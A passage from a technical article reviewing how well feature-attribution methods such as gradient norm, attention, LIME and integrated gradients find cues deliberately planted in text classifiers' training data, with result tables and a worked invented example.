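| LSTM | Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
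| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT | Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
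| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was the best method overall and found nearly every cue. For the LSTM, it typically found one token of a two-token cue and missed the other. Even in SST-2's short texts, a reader would have to check the LSTM's top 15 tokens on average to find both tokens of an ordered pair, while the top two were enough for BERT.

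The type of cue also affected the results. On the LSTM, gradient × input found all the single-token cues, but its precision dropped to 0.35 on IMDb when the cue was a token in context. A test with only single-token cues would have made the method look completely reliable.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging the entries of each gradient vector instead of taking the vector's length gave a precision of only about 0.4. The choice between explaining logits and explaining probabilities made a clear difference only for integrated gradients, and increasing that method's number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped.

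On BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline have identical precision in all nine settings, possibly because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. If the researchers took gradients just before that rescaling, shrinking the vectors would hardly change the output until they reached zero, and both scores would be mostly rounding error. The poor results might then be due more to where the researchers took the gradients than to the two formulas.

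All the figures come from one training run per classifier. The study didn't test attention scores, even though its LSTM has an attention layer, so it doesn't show whether the gradient norm finds cues better than attention does.

### Planted cues and attention

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested the attention weights of a bidirectional LSTM on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Only the articles could predict the label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy without them. The LSTM exceeded 97%, but articles received 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

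In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When these articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. The standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, so the result varied widely between runs. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, slightly less than the 12.6% for the uninformative articles in the first half.

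The LSTM may have carried information from "the" to later words, but a reader who saw "beer" highlighted would still be wrong about which word determined the label.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue of several tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small decoder model, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the reviews contained the "negative" actor's name. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled nearly all such conflicting cases.

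They compared integrated gradients and LIME with a new score based on attention:

score of token i = sum over selected heads of attention weight × label effect of the token's value

The label effect is how far the value pushes the difference between the two labels' logits. The score therefore resembles the signed weight × value products for the restaurant review. The test used 1,000 positive reviews, each once with the planted name and once with a random name. The new score and LIME separated the planted name from random names better than integrated gradients did, and the new score left the widest gap between the planted and random names.

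Switching off the selected heads reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 to 6 percentage points and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. This is good evidence that those heads carried much of the cue's effect. However, Eshuijs and colleagues designed the score after studying how GPT-2 processed this cue. They also checked only whether the planted name scored higher than a random name, not whether it scored higher than the rest of the review. They did not test raw attention weights or the gradient norm.

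### Planting a phrase and scoring a span

Bastings and colleagues planted cues made of two tokens that could be up to 50 tokens apart, so a single short span often couldn't contain both. A test of span-level explanations should instead use an unbroken phrase as the cue and measure the chosen span's precision and recall against it. Recall alone is not enough, because a span covering the whole text would have perfect recall.

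The following numbers are invented. Suppose a retrained copy of the restaurant classifier has learned that "table booked by phone" indicates a negative review. These four words have unnormalised attentions of 2, 2, 1 and 5 and values of −1, −4, 0 and −8, and the other tokens keep their old numbers. Adding the phrase to the end of the restaurant review lowers the logit from 1.0 to −2.0, so the label becomes negative. The table compares three ways of combining the token scores:

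| Token score | Rule | "table booked by phone" | "superb food" | Full stop | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Sum | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Planted phrase |
| Attention weight | Mean | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.15 | Full stop |
| Attention weight | Maximum | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Planted phrase |
| Gradient norm | Sum | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.47 | Planted phrase |
| Gradient norm | Mean | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 | Planted phrase |
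| Gradient norm | Maximum | 1.52 | 0.61 | 0.47 | Planted phrase |

The gradient norm finds the planted phrase with the mean, the sum or the maximum, but attention finds it only with the sum or the maximum. A study that used only one rule could therefore favor the gradient norm or report a tie, depending on the rule.

Precision and recall also depend on the rule for selecting tokens. The four tokens with the largest gradient norms are "phone", "superb", the full stop and "food", so precision and recall are both 25%. The best run of four adjacent tokens is exactly the planted phrase, so both are 100%. A run of six still has full recall, but its precision drops to 67%.

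The example also shows that such a test can penalize an accurate explanation. Deleting "table booked by" leaves the logit at −2.0, so "phone" alone is enough to produce the same output. Highlighting only "phone" would therefore be accurate, but its recall against the four-word phrase would be 25%. To make the whole phrase necessary, researchers can add training texts that contain only part of it and leave those texts' labels unchanged, as Bastings and colleagues did for two-token cues. They should then check that the classifier stops following the cue when any word is missing.

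Eshuijs and colleagues compared taking the sum and the maximum of the token scores in a name and found only small, varying differences. The sum usually worked well for their attention-based score, while the maximum was sometimes better for LIME and integrated gradients.

Averaging token scores can dilute the evidence more when a span is much longer than the evidence itself. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* trained language models on fictitious facts and tried to trace the models' answers back to the training documents. Averaging over a whole document diluted the evidence. Using log-odds gradients and combining only the top token scores raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The task is different, but averaging could also dilute the score of a sentence-length highlight if only one phrase in it matters.

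### Finding cues that nobody planted

Success with planted cues can justify using a method to search for unknown ones. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) used BERT's gradient norm to search whole datasets. They represented each text by its five highest-scoring tokens and their scores, then grouped similar texts automatically. In a trial with a planted two-token cue, one group contained all 227 texts with the cue and no others.

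They then applied the method to 2,500 IMDb reviews that BERT had labelled negative. In one of the resulting groups, 98% of the reviews contained a numerical rating such as "3/10", which reveals the label. When the reviews were grouped by word statistics, average embeddings or BERT's final representation instead, no group had more than 16% of reviews with such a rating.

However, the group included only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the others had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. The gradient norm may have missed the rating in those reviews, or BERT may have relied on other words. A planted cue largely avoids this uncertainty because researchers have already checked that the classifier relies on it.

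Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested directly whether BERT relies on ratings in reviews. Removing the rating changed BERT's label for 9% of test reviews, and replacing it with the extreme opposite rating changed the label for 38%. Plain gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64% of reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%, compared with 1.7% for random tokens. Integrated gradients' advantage seems to contradict the planted-cue results, but Bastings and colleagues say that Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries, which worked poorly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' own tests.

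Developers also have to recognise a cue when they see it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives, first names and pronouns in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to identify them. The students identified 31.6% of the cues when shown highlights from integrated gradients, and 47.0% when shown highlights on influential training examples instead. The study is small, but it shows that a highlighted cue can still go unnoticed among other highlighted words.

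Ravuru and Srivastava search for cues without using token scores. A language model proposes text patterns as small programs, and the researchers keep those associated with a label and then test whether the classifier relies on them. They found no exploited patterns in sentiment classifiers, but the two earlier studies indicate that BERT can use ratings in IMDb reviews. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a classifier uses no such cues.

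### How far the results apply to ordinary decisions

Made-up tokens that always determine the label are much simpler than the evidence in most reviews. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) kept the texts natural by changing only the labels. They chose two ordinary words at random and gave the same label to every training text that contained both. For example, a classifier might learn that reviews with both "service" and "food" are negative. Sippy and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and a simple method that repeatedly removes the most influential word, but not gradients or attention. The simple method did best in most cases on the models that were hard to interpret directly.

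When the cue is an ordinary word, the classifier may learn a related word instead. If the cue is "service" and "waiter" nearly always appears with it, a faithful explanation could highlight "waiter" and score lower. Sippy and colleagues therefore repeat the test with different random words, average the results, and use the averages only to compare methods.

Even a made-up cue may not be the only thing the classifier uses. Near-perfect accuracy shows that the cue usually decides the label, but other words can still affect the probability. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their test with cues that contradicted each text's original label, and got very similar results.

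Natural cues are often unreliable, so a classifier may give them only some weight. Eshuijs and colleagues found that when an actor's name matched the label in 80% of its training reviews, a misleading name lowered accuracy by just 4 percentage points. Nobody knows exactly how much credit the name should receive here. *Hide and Seek* (2026) avoids this question by planting a cue in images at rates from 0% to 100% and checking whether the scores for genuine features fall as the classifier relies more on the cue. Scores from its own method tracked this change closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Researchers could run the same test on text.

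A cue can also influence a decision by being absent. If only negative reviews contain "#0", a classifier can treat its absence as evidence for "positive", but an explanation then has no token to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a cue could appear, whether or not it does.

A method could also pass this test by always ranking unusual tokens highly. To check for this, researchers can apply the method to a classifier trained without the cue, using texts that contain it. If that classifier ignores the cue but the method still ranks it first, the earlier success is not evidence of faithfulness.

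Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on classifiers with known cues before using it on the real classifier. The test should use the same architecture and several cues that resemble the evidence the developer expects to find. A good result shows that the method can detect those cues in that kind of model, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will correctly explain an ordinary decision based on many weaker pieces of evidence.
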